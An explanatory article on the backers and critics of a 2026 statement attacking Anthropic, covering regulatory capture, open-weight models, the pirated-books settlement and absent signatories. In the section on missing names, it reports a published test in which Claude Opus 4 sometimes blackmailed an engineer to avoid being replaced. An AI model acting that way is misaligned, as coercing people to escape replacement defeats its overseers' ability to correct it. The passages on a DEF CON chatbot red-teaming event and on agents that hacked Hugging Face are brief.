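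Marcus had written more fully two months earlier, the day after Coxon's resignation. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejected the idea that AI might wipe out humanity within a few years. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, and he has never seen a convincing account of how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. He found Soares and Yudkowsky's book weak on this point but praised it as a call to take AI risk seriously.

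Yet Marcus does not think Anthropic is bluffing. He found good reason to believe that people at some AI companies really fear extinction, and he was alarmed that many had found justifications for carrying on regardless. So a prominent doubter takes the second branch of the argument. Newport, a computer scientist who is not on the first list, reacts in much the same way in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He also wrote *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. Both men see recklessness rather than the sales trick that doubters would be expected to see.

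Marcus himself fears concentrated power. He blames it on the people he calls doomers, several of whom also signed the statement. Each time they warn that AI will kill everyone, he says, venture capitalists invest billions more. He offers little evidence that the warnings caused the investment. Revenue was also growing fast, and investors might have paid as much for a company that never mentioned extinction.

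Marcus also had a financial objection, separate from the question of safety. Eight days before the statement appeared, he explained in *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (Marcus, 2026) why he would not buy the shares. He pointed to the company's huge spending commitments and to a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, although it had never made a profit, except possibly in one unusual quarter.

### Émile Torres and Rumman Chowdhury

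Émile Torres, a philosopher and journalist, belonged for ten years to the circles that first promoted the idea of superintelligence and is now one of their harshest critics. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says people who hold these views want superintelligence because they hope it will lead to a civilization of digital beings spread across the universe.

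Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, applied this to Anthropic two weeks after the statement. Anthropic studies whether its models might have experiences that matter morally, and it has banned abusive treatment of Claude. Torres fears that utilitarians at AI companies will persuade governments to give AI systems moral standing. Since there could be trillions of such systems, their interests might then outweigh those of humans. This is probably close to Torres's reason for signing, but that is an inference.

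It is also nearly the same argument that Hendrycks made in September, and it has a similar weakness. Studying whether an AI can suffer does not commit anyone to replacing humanity with it. Torres cites Amodei's prediction that people may be able to leave their biology behind within three to eight years, but an option for some people is very different from a plan to replace everyone.

Torres and Pinker are an unlikely pair of signatories, almost as unlikely as Torres and Guillaume Verdon, whose movement Torres has opposed for years. In 2019 Torres attacked *Enlightenment Now* in Salon and urged readers to search it for errors that Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed". *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a blog post that defended the book, mentions the dangers of AI as one of the subjects on which they differed. They still seem to differ,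 but Pinker's mockery of trillions of uploaded minds is much like what Torres might write.

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, led Twitter's machine learning ethics team until Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and dismissed most of its staff. In 2023 she helped organize an event at the DEF CON hacker conference where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots misbehave. Anthropic supplied one of the models. She is mainly interested in the harm that existing AI systems do, such as discrimination and false information.

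Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming an AI for decisions its makers took. On this view, even a warning that AI could "escape human control" is suspect, because it shifts attention from the people who choose to build and sell the AI to what the machine might do. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also cares most about present harms, and she told a news outlet that Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Chowdhury's work suggests that she probably agrees.

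### The scientists

Some of the scientists have knowledge that helps with questions like whether Anthropic makes the world safer or more dangerous. Such questions are harder than checking whether the company changed a policy, which takes no scientific training. The connections this section draws between their work and the statement are again inferences.

Sheldon Glashow shared the 1979 Nobel prize in physics for helping to show that electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force are aspects of a single force. He has also written about unlikely catastrophes. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider near New York would create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. Glashow and the physicist Richard Wilson concluded in *Nature* that the collider was safe. The best evidence was that cosmic rays have struck the Moon with comparable energies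 for billions of years without destroying it. There is no similar natural evidence about self-improving AI, so anyone who wants to show that it is safe will need a different kind of argument.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, largely for teaching machines to reason about probability. He is equally well known for his work on cause and effect, in which he distinguishes three levels of question:

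- What does seeing X tell us about Y? Pearl writes this as P(Y | X), and observations alone can answer it.
- What happens to Y if someone makes X happen? This is P(Y | do(X)), and answering it takes an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.
- Given what did happen, what would have happened to Y if X had been different?

Anthropic's defence and the strongest criticism of it both depend on the third level. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to see whether the race would have been slower. AI development sped up after the company's founding in 2021, but ChatGPT's release, better chips and eager investors could also explain that. Pearl's methods can't settle the question, but they make people state the assumptions behind their answers. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have done much of that.

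Three of the signatories have a Fields Medal, which is awarded every four years to mathematicians under 40. Peter Scholze of Bonn won in 2018 for work connecting geometry and number theory. In 2020 he publicly asked for help checking one of his proofs by computer, because he was not completely sure of it and feared that other mathematicians would trust his reputation instead of reading the details. The check took about a year and a half and confirmed the proof. Someone who wants his own work checked by others might be impatient with a company that evaluates its own safety.

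James Maynard of Oxford won the Fields Medal in 2022, mainly for his work on prime numbers, which gives him no special knowledge of Anthropic. David Mumford, who won in 1974 for work in algebraic geometry, later spent decades on computer vision and mathematical models of perception. He has therefore worked in AI himself, though mostly before large language models.

With ten others, they make up the largest academic group on the first list. A few of the ten have more relevant expertise than the medallists:

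| Signatory | Relevant work |
|---|---|
| Adam Oberman, McGill | Co-wrote a 2025 paper with Yoshua Bengio on catastrophic risks from superintelligent agents |
| Will Fithian, Berkeley | Studies how to correct statistical results when researchers choose what to test after looking at the data |
| Noah Giansiracusa, Bentley | Wrote a book on how algorithms create and prevent fake news |

Fithian's subject applies directly to AI developers, which often choose their own safety tests and decide which results to publish. The rest include distinguished probabilists, geometers and mathematical physicists whose research has little to do with AI.

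At least two things could explain why so many mathematicians signed. AI began solving famous problems in their field in 2026, including Navier–Stokes, so they saw sooner than most people how fast it was improving. They also know one another, and a few early signatures may have brought in others. Although a Fields Medal is good evidence that someone can follow a difficult argument, it isn't evidence that they have read Anthropic's safety policy.

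The other scientists disagree about the danger as much as the rest of the coalition does. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought for decades that machines with human abilities were very far off. In 2023 he said recent progress had changed his mind and terrified him. Geoffrey Miller works in evolutionary psychology, a field Pinker draws on heavily, but Miller considers advanced AI a grave threat and wants society to treat building it as shameful. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, proposed in 2004 that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen their orders for dangerous sequences. He is well placed to judge warnings that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a danger Anthropic also takes seriously.

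### The authors and the pirated books

The authors on the list have a more concrete grievance. Anthropic trained its models on books without asking their writers, and it downloaded millions of the copies from pirate websites.

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. The case revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, most of them from two illegal online libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

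In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on books was "fair use", an exception in American copyright law, because the model used them to produce something very different. He also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully scan books it had bought, but had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, whatever it did with them afterwards. His ruling quoted Amodei's reason for not buying or licensing books, which was to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

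The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the piracy. Under American law a jury can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work if the infringement was deliberate. The case covered about 482,000 works, so the company might have owed anything from about $360 million to $72 billion. It agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave preliminary approval that month after first demanding more detail about how authors would be paid. The main terms were these:

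- Anthropic would pay about $3,000 for each work, before legal fees. For most general books, the author and the publisher would split the money equally unless their contract provided otherwise.
- It would destroy the pirated files that it had downloaded from the two libraries.
- Authors gave up claims over past copying only. They kept the right to sue over what Claude writes, and Anthropic got no licence for future training.

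The number of works was much smaller than seven million because many files were duplicates and the case covered only books with a timely US copyright registration. Authors who had never registered their books received nothing.

The settlement was the largest known in American copyright history, but it was about 2% of the maximum damages and, by the time of the IPO, about 0.1% of Anthropic's valuation. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, the largest organization of professional writers in the United States, welcomed it as a strong message to AI developers. But the Guild had sought for years to require companies to get an author's permission, and the ruling on training went against that.

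Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, has pressed the same demand from inside the AI industry. He led the audio work at Stability AI until November 2023, when he resigned because the company considered it fair use to train on copyrighted work without consent. He then founded Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies if they train only on material they have permission to use. In 2024 he organized his own one-sentence statement, which called unlicensed training an unjust threat to creative people's livelihoods, and tens of thousands of them signed it. Music publishers have also sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and the books settlement did not cover that case.

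The novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig probably signed over similar concerns. Harris used to chair the Society of Authors, a British union that campaigns against training AI on books without permission. Copyright seems less likely to have motivated some of the other writers. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, co-founded a school that urges talented people to leave comfortable careers and work on the world's most serious problems. He may resent an AI company that attracts the same idealists. Joe Allen's book *Dark Aeon* attacks transhumanism from the political right, so he has little in common with Torres beyond opposing it.

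None of the statement's seven assertions is about copyright. The piracy is still evidence about the company's character, because it happened in Anthropic's first two years, before it had stock-market investors to please, and because its founders knew of a lawful alternative and judged it too much trouble. It is weaker as a reason to single Anthropic out, because Meta took books from one of the same illegal libraries, and the Authors Guild's own lawsuit, filed in 2023 with George R. R. Martin, John Grisham and other novelists, is against OpenAI.

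## Technology founders and accelerationists who signed

Several of the technology founders on the first list want more people to build powerful AI. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who used to work on quantum computing, founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. He fears that Anthropic will use safety rules to lock out its competitors. Thomas Wolf, George Hotz, Joseph Jacks and Matt White have spent much of their careers on open-source software, and they probably worry more that a few closed companies will control AI. Igor Babuschkin and Geoff Ralston invest in AI safety, which puts them closer to the campaigners. The programmer Rob Pike may have signed partly because of an email that Claude sent him.

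Verdon's views on Anthropic come from posts he wrote on X in the weeks before the statement appeared, so they are not strictly reasons for signing it. This section infers the other seven signatories' reasons from their work and earlier remarks, and any of the seven may have given their own reasons elsewhere.

### The regulatory-capture argument

Accelerationists think Anthropic profits from warning the public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. On their account, such warnings lead legislators to make developers test their models, or obtain a licence, before release. The tests cost roughly the same however many customers a developer has. In a hypothetical case, rules that cost $20 million a year to follow would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and twice the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Small developers, and many who give their models away, therefore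 give up or never start, which leaves the survivors with less competition. The company that warned loudest benefits most, because legislators are likely to treat it as an expert and ask for its help with the rules.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, has repeatedly made this case against Anthropic. In Fortune's (2026) summary, he claims that Anthropic uses fear to get stringent rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The same article reports that the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". This account is second-hand and Baker did not name his sources, so it deserves little weight.

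The standard historical example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled what airlines could fly between American cities. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) points out that the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. George Stigler used the same example in the 1971 paper that made capture a standard idea in economics.

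Anthropic has instead proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that would screen advanced models before release, according to Axios. The FAA checks whether aircraft are safe and doesn't decide how many airlines the market needs. Many new airlines have started under its rules since Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. But very few companies build large airliners, partly because certifying a new design is expensive. An AI developer is more like an aircraft maker than an airline, so the comparison supports the accelerationists more than Anthropic might want.

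The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors. Accelerationists see Anthropic as both. Evidence that Amodei has feared AI since 2013 is a good answer to the claim that his warnings are a sales trick, but not to the claim that the rules would enrich him anyway.

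### Verdon's version and the evidence for it

Dellinger reports that Verdon is worried about how much power Anthropic is accumulating and about the company locking others into safety requirements. Unlike the safety campaigners, he doesn't object that Anthropic neglects the precautions it recommends. He has shown little enthusiasm for slowing AI down for safety reasons.

His wider philosophy explains the difference. Verdon believes that fast growth in technology will solve the problems it creates, and that competition between many developers is a better safeguard than control by a few. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded for a documentary, includes a chapter of about seven minutes called "Doomers Power Centralization". He has also written that he "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that he does not think minds have to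 be human. Someone with that view is unlikely to worry much about AI escaping human control, but can still object strongly to one company controlling it.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic would gain from the rules it wants. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that developers of closed models benefit when officials scrutinize open-weight models more closely. Anthropic also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties for noncompliance. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Regular outside testing is the kind of fixed cost the argument concerns.

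Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta also feared that tighter restrictions might cement the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to reporting that Techdirt quotes. Their worry supports Verdon's conclusion but not his reasoning. These companies can afford any number of safety tests, so the cost of compliance can hardly have been what worried them. Several make open-weight models or sell chips to people who use them, and they would lose business if the rules made such models harder to release.

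However, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules mainly protected the largest developers. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill and later backed a lighter one. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) takes this record as a sign that the company supports the safety bills it prefers. That preference may well be self-serving, but a company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would have wanted the stricter bill.

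Anthropic was also the first to suffer from the kind of power it had asked for. It had urged governments to create an "authority with teeth" to block unsafe models, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*. On 21 June 2026, the US government used export-control law to make Anthropic block access to its own Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were offline for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic had wanted regulation to burden its competitors, this was a setback. The Examiner thinks Anthropic could still benefit, because the episode left the industry wanting a more predictable legal process, and a formal licensing system would be one.

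Anthropic's best reply is in a post of 27 July 2026 on its website, where Amodei welcomed proposals to test only the most capable models and entirely exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. That would remove the burden from most small developers. But the exemption depends on a model's capability, not its developer's wealth, so a startup would have to pay for tests once its model was good enough to compete with Anthropic's. Amodei can correctly answer that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever built it, but the startup would still have to pay.

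Verdon has good evidence that some of Anthropic's proposals would favour large closed developers, but much less that Anthropic warns about AI in order to get that advantage.

### The case for open weights

Apart from the question of who can afford safety tests, supporters of open-weight models see them as protection against a future in which a handful of companies decide who may use AI and for what. A company that offers a closed model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, runs it on computers it controls and can change the model, raise the price or cut off a customer. People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own machines for as long as they like. Researchers also want these models because they can study and modify them more freely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese open-weight models would be a "big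 problem for doing research".

The shutdown of June 2026 was a good illustration, because Washington could not have taken back models that people had already downloaded.

A month later the dispute became public. Reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July technology companies published a letter against restrictions, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led it. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 25 companies signed on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, and that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend. PPC Land gives a total of 77 organizations. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that did not sign. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models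 only days before, so signing was weak evidence of a commitment to openness.

Amodei's post of 27 July was his answer. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments, who would ignore it. He asked instead for three things:

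- stricter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years.

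The software developer Xe Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that Anthropic is asking for what amounts to a ban, whatever the company calls it. Amodei's own description of open-weight models supports this objection. He wrote that it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. If two equally capable models, one closed and one open, were tested for how much harm a determined user could do, the closed model's developer could pass by watching for dangerous requests and refusing them, but the open model's developer couldn't, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. A rule that treats both models identically on paper would then keep only the open one off the market.

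Whether that happens depends on details Amodei left open, mainly how capable a model must be before it is tested and what counts as a pass. He wrote that the tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called the position defensible in principle but noted that it well suits a developer with plenty of capital.

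If a model could help an amateur start a pandemic, the purpose of the test would be to keep it off the market. Supporters of open weights have a stronger argument when they ask who sets the threshold, because it should not be Anthropic.

### What the founders' work suggests

Thomas Wolf is a co-founder and the chief science officer of Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open-weight models. In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model*, he disputed Amodei's prediction that AI could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. Wolf thought language models resembled excellent students, who answer questions well but seldom ask the ones that overturn a field. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 have weakened that argument, but the essay shows that he doubted Anthropic's account of AI well before the statement. If his main concern had been his own company's security,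 he would have had more reason to sign something against OpenAI, whose agents hacked Hugging Face.

George Hotz became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. His company comma.ai makes driver-assistance devices that run on open-source software, and the tiny corp sells computers that let people run AI models themselves. In debates in 2023, he argued that the danger was only a few people having powerful AI, and that the remedy was to spread it widely. The last part of the statement, which accuses Anthropic of an "attempt to amass power", fits that view closely.

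Joseph Jacks founded OSS Capital, which invests in young companies built on open-source software. Matt White, the founding executive director of the Open Intelligence Foundation, was the lead author of a 2024 framework that grades how open an AI model is by which of its parts the developer has published. The framework was intended partly to expose "openwashing", in which companies call a model open while withholding most of what others would need to reproduce it. The charge of "safety branding" is a similar complaint about the use of the word "safety".

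Rob Pike helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard way for computers to encode text. On Christmas Day 2025 he received an email from Claude thanking him for his work. A nonprofit called Sage, not Anthropic, had given several AI agents email accounts and told them to perform acts of kindness. Pike responded with a furious public post aimed at the whole AI industry, about the trillions of dollars it was spending and the damage it was doing to society and the planet.

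Igor Babuschkin quit xAI in August 2025 and, according to Dellinger, set up a firm that invests in AI safety research. He now also runs a company called River AI. Babuschkin said at the time he left xAI that a dinner with Max Tegmark had helped inspire the investment firm, and both men had signed CAIS's 2023 statement. His reasons for signing the MisAnthropic Statement are therefore probably close to Tegmark's.

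Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, set up the Safe AI Fund in 2025 to back companies that make AI safer. He and Babuschkin are in the technology group because of their jobs, but little in their records suggests they share Verdon's fear of regulation.

### Commercial interests

Most of these people could gain or lose money depending on how well Anthropic does or what rules it gets passed. The table lists their most likely interests, based on their businesses.

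| Signatory | Business or former employer | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Wolf | Hugging Face | Loses if rules discourage open-weight models; gains if customers prefer them to Claude |
| George Hotz | the tiny corp, comma.ai | Sells more computers if people run models themselves |
| Guillaume Verdon | Extropic, which develops chips for AI | Gains from more spending on AI and fewer limits on computing power |
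| Joseph Jacks | OSS Capital | Owns stakes in companies that closed AI services may displace |
| Matt White | Open Intelligence Foundation | Has a professional stake in openness more than a financial one |
| Igor Babuschkin | River AI; formerly xAI | May still own part of xAI, which competes with Anthropic |
| Geoff Ralston | Safe AI Fund | Gains if companies or laws demand more safety work |
| Rob Pike | Retired from Google | Little, unless he kept shares in Google, which both competes with Anthropic and owns part of it |

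Some of these interests conflict. Jacks's companies would probably prefer light regulation, while compulsory testing would bring customers to the startups that Ralston funds. Wolf's position is also mixed, because Amazon and Google have invested in both Hugging Face and Anthropic.

Dellinger thinks Babuschkin's signature needs a caveat. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents its Colossus data centre to Anthropic for training Claude, and Dellinger doubts that a company worried about dangerous superintelligence would do that. This is a fair criticism of SpaceX but a weak one of Babuschkin, who had left xAI 15 months before he signed. If he still has a stake, he now benefits from Anthropic's rent as well as from xAI's success against Anthropic, so the stake gives him no clear reason to attack Anthropic.

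The statement's title borrows what Dellinger calls Elon Musk's favourite insult for Anthropic. The company's name comes from the Greek word for a human being, and a misanthrope dislikes people. Musk was not on the first list of signatories. He may not have been asked, or he may have had business reasons not to sign. He controls SpaceX, and signing would have meant accusing Anthropic, a large tenant, of recklessness just before its share sale. His absence may also have suited CAIS, because a direct competitor's signature would have made the statement easier to dismiss, and Hendrycks already had ties to xAI.

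### What an interest does to a signature

The signatories' interests matter for claims that nobody can look up, such as whether Anthropic is "reckless", because readers must rely partly on the signatories' judgement, but not for charges that anyone can check, such as the dropped promise to pause.

A signature counts as evidence to the extent that the person would have been less likely to sign if the charge were false. In terms of probability,

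odds after the signature = odds before × P(signs if true) / P(signs if false).

In a hypothetical example, a founder whose business would benefit from the statement might have a 90% chance of signing if the charge is true and an 80% chance if it is false. A reader who thought the charge was as likely true as false should raise that estimate only to 53% after seeing his signature. A scholar with nothing to gain might have a 40% chance of signing if the charge is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so her signature alone would raise the same reader's estimate from 50% to 89%. A signer's interest in the statement makes the signature less informative, but it doesn't make the charge less likely to be true.

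People with a stake in an issue sometimes also know more about it. Wolf's company works with open-weight developers every day, so he is better placed than most Harvard professors to judge how much a testing rule would burden them. His explanation is therefore worth hearing, and readers can check his argument even though they can't check his motive.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, whose warnings may help it raise money and win favourable rules but are not false for that reason. An accelerationist who sells chips and dismisses a warning because Anthropic profits from it has to accept that readers may dismiss his criticism on the same grounds. Yandle's story fits the coalition as well as it fits Anthropic, because the safety campaigners make the moral case and some of the founders would benefit if customers trusted Anthropic less.

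### Opposite demands

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, another signatory, has publicly debated both Hotz and Verdon about the dangers of AI. Nate Soares's institute wants limits on AI chips and large training runs, which would restrict the market that Verdon's company hopes to supply and might close it. Many campaigners would also ban releasing the most powerful models as open weights, because a government could never recall the copies of a dangerous one.

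Many open-source developers and accelerationists fought SB 1047, which CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored. An early version required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it. Legislators later limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled, but much of the opposition continued.

The two camps also want opposite changes to Anthropic's proposals. Most of the safety campaigners want more than testing before release, while Verdon thinks even that goes too far. If Anthropic backed a strict licensing law, Soares would have a reason to think better of the company, but Verdon would take it as proof that he was right to sign.

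## Who declined, who is absent and why

Nathan Lambert declined to sign, though he has much in common with the open-source founders who did. He argues for open-weight models, founded Trillium Labs and used to work at Hugging Face, which Thomas Wolf co-founded. According to Dellinger, Lambert wrote on X that he does believe "Anthropic is power seeking" and that it doesn't acknowledge the risks it creates, but that he found the statement "too strong" for his taste.

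Lambert already thought that Anthropic wants power, so he must have objected to something else, most likely the judgements, such as "reckless" and "not a safe AI company". His complaint about unacknowledged risks also differs from the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that Anthropic warns about AI. The two are compatible if he meant the risks that Anthropic creates by growing, rather than the risks of AI in general.

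An advocate of open models stands to gain if customers trust Anthropic less, so his refusal to sign is more informative than one from somebody who depends on the company. It is still one man's view of the wording. Others may have explained their refusals to smaller audiences.

### Criticism of the text

Dellinger, a journalist, criticized the statement on the day it appeared. He thought CAIS had kept it so vague that almost anyone could sign it comfortably. He also said Hendrycks had a history of uniting people behind agreeable but "ultimately meaningless" statements, citing the 2023 sentence on extinction.

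Lambert's refusal counts against the criticism that anyone could sign the statement, because he already distrusts Anthropic and the text still put him off. The statement is vague about Anthropic's actions but blunt in its judgment of the company, so some readers may find it empty and others too harsh.

The statement's bluntest phrase, "not a safe AI company", is also its least defined. The signatories don't say what Anthropic would have to change to make it false. A critic raised a similar objection to Mikhail Samin's essay calling Anthropic untrustworthy, complaining that the word meant little unless Samin said whether he was comparing Anthropic with other AI developers, companies in general or a fixed standard. The critic wanted fewer accusations with better support, because a long list can spread distrust without showing that the company broke any particular rule. Samin replied that he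 held the essay to the standards of journalism and would correct anything unfair.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) presents the statement as a challenge to the "disconnect" between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct, so "not a safe AI company" may simply mean that Anthropic isn't what it advertises. That reading gives CAIS a better defense of its phrase. It holds Anthropic to its own standard, which the company could meet by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them.

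### The wrong company and the wrong allies

People who think CAIS picked the wrong target can cite some of the signatories' own work. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, three of whose officers signed, again ranked Anthropic first for safety, this time among nine developers. *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and led five of the six categories. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, scoring 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33.

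The same ranking partly supports the signatories. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counted Anthropic among the companies that once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still kept some limits, including on fully autonomous weapons, and its refusal to drop them led to its clash with the US Department of War.

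The signatories' main reply, given on the website of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, is that only Anthropic trades on being a safety company. A high ranking doesn't refute this, since a company can be the best of nine and still promise more than it delivers. But the ranking is a good reason not to treat the statement as advice to switch to a competitor.

Amodei has used a version of the wrong-company objection himself. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to So8res, Amodei instead argued that Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed Amodei's account almost immediately.

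Some safety researchers think critics have been too hard on Anthropic. One has publicly called his past focus on the company a mistake, citing its safety teams, its better safety culture and its costly decisions. He advises engineers who insist on making AI more capable to do so at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as his second choice. This is sensible advice for people who would otherwise join a less careful developer, but it does harm if, as Holly Elmore fears, it brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out of that work.

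A different objection concerns CAIS's co-signatories. Dellinger pointed to the pairing of Torres and Verdon and called the factions' reasons "usually self-serving". Hendrycks replied, in the remark that Constantin reported, that they all recognize the same danger. That explains why they could sign together but doesn't show whether doing so was wise. A legislator who opposes every AI safety law can now quote CAIS against a developer that supported one, and ignore whatever else CAIS recommends. CAIS may have found this acceptable because the statement asks for no particular policy and so doesn't commit CAIS to anything Verdon wants.

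Anthropic employees have answered earlier attacks on the company. One who joined in 2021 dismissed a critical essay as one-sided and said they would have quit and spoken out years ago if they agreed with it. This employee had written down in advance some events that would make them leave, including a severe or wilful breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. They had also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Another forum user reasonably asked what could still count as a breach, given that Anthropic had rewritten the policy in February.

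### The missing names

Five well-known people who have warned about AI were not on the first list: Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo. Each may have refused, wanted more time, missed the email or never received an invitation.

Absence from the first list proves little, since Russell was not on it but signed within days. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, was on the first list. Hundreds of people signed after the first day, and any of the remaining four could be among them.

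**Hinton** and **Bengio**, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both signed the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) earlier warning about extinction, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). CAIS knew how to reach them and had good reason to, so it probably contacted them about the new statement. Hinton doesn't seem to have commented on it. Fear of losing money seems unlikely to explain his silence, since he left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about AI.

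Bengio has used Anthropic's research to argue for caution. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals of its own. In his announcement he cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a test to avoid being replaced. That is a criticism of where the technology is going more than of Anthropic, which ran the test and published the result.

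**Yudkowsky** has openly criticized Amodei, including on the website of the book he wrote with Soares. Around the time the investor Jaan Tallinn put money into Anthropic, Yudkowsky and Soares also spoke with him about whether investing would signal approval of the company. Soares signed the statement, so if Yudkowsky chose not to sign, the reason is more likely a disagreement over tactics than approval of Anthropic.

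**Kokotajlo**, lead author of the forecast AI 2027, doesn't seem to have said what he thinks of the statement. He too is unlikely to stay silent for money. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

Some of Anthropic's best-informed critics were missing from the first list too. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had all criticized the company under their own names, so they were evidently not afraid to. They may disagree with the statement's verdict. In October Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still "insufficient to meet the moment". Someone with that view could accept most of the charges and still not want to "reject" Anthropic.

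Readers faced a similar puzzle when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jeff Dean of Google did not sign CAIS's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. LeCun's absence was easy to interpret, unlike Dean's, because LeCun had publicly dismissed such fears.

### Hendrycks's claim of silent agreement

Hendrycks gave a more troubling explanation for some of the absences. He wrote on X that "numerous" AI safety groups had privately told CAIS they agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". Dellinger quotes his conclusion that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

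Hendrycks named no group or funder and did not say that anyone had made a threat. "Numerous" could mean five groups or fifty. He was also promoting the statement, which looks stronger if many more people agree with it than signed. But he could hardly name people who had spoken to him in confidence because they feared for their budgets.

His conclusion about capture goes well beyond what those private conversations show. The first list includes 26 people from safety organizations and campaign groups, so it is hard to believe that Anthropic had captured almost all of its watchdogs. The claim is more plausible for groups that work closely with AI developers. Nobody on the first list gave an affiliation with METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research, all of which study how advanced models behave. But a group that tests models also has good professional reasons not to campaign against the companies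 that make them.

### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's founders and staff may give away far more money than AI safety groups are used to receiving. Philanthropists gave somewhere above $100 million a year to AI safety around 2024. The figures below use the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion.

| Source | Approximate size | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders | $118 billion | Each owns about 1.4% of Anthropic and has promised to give away 80% of that |
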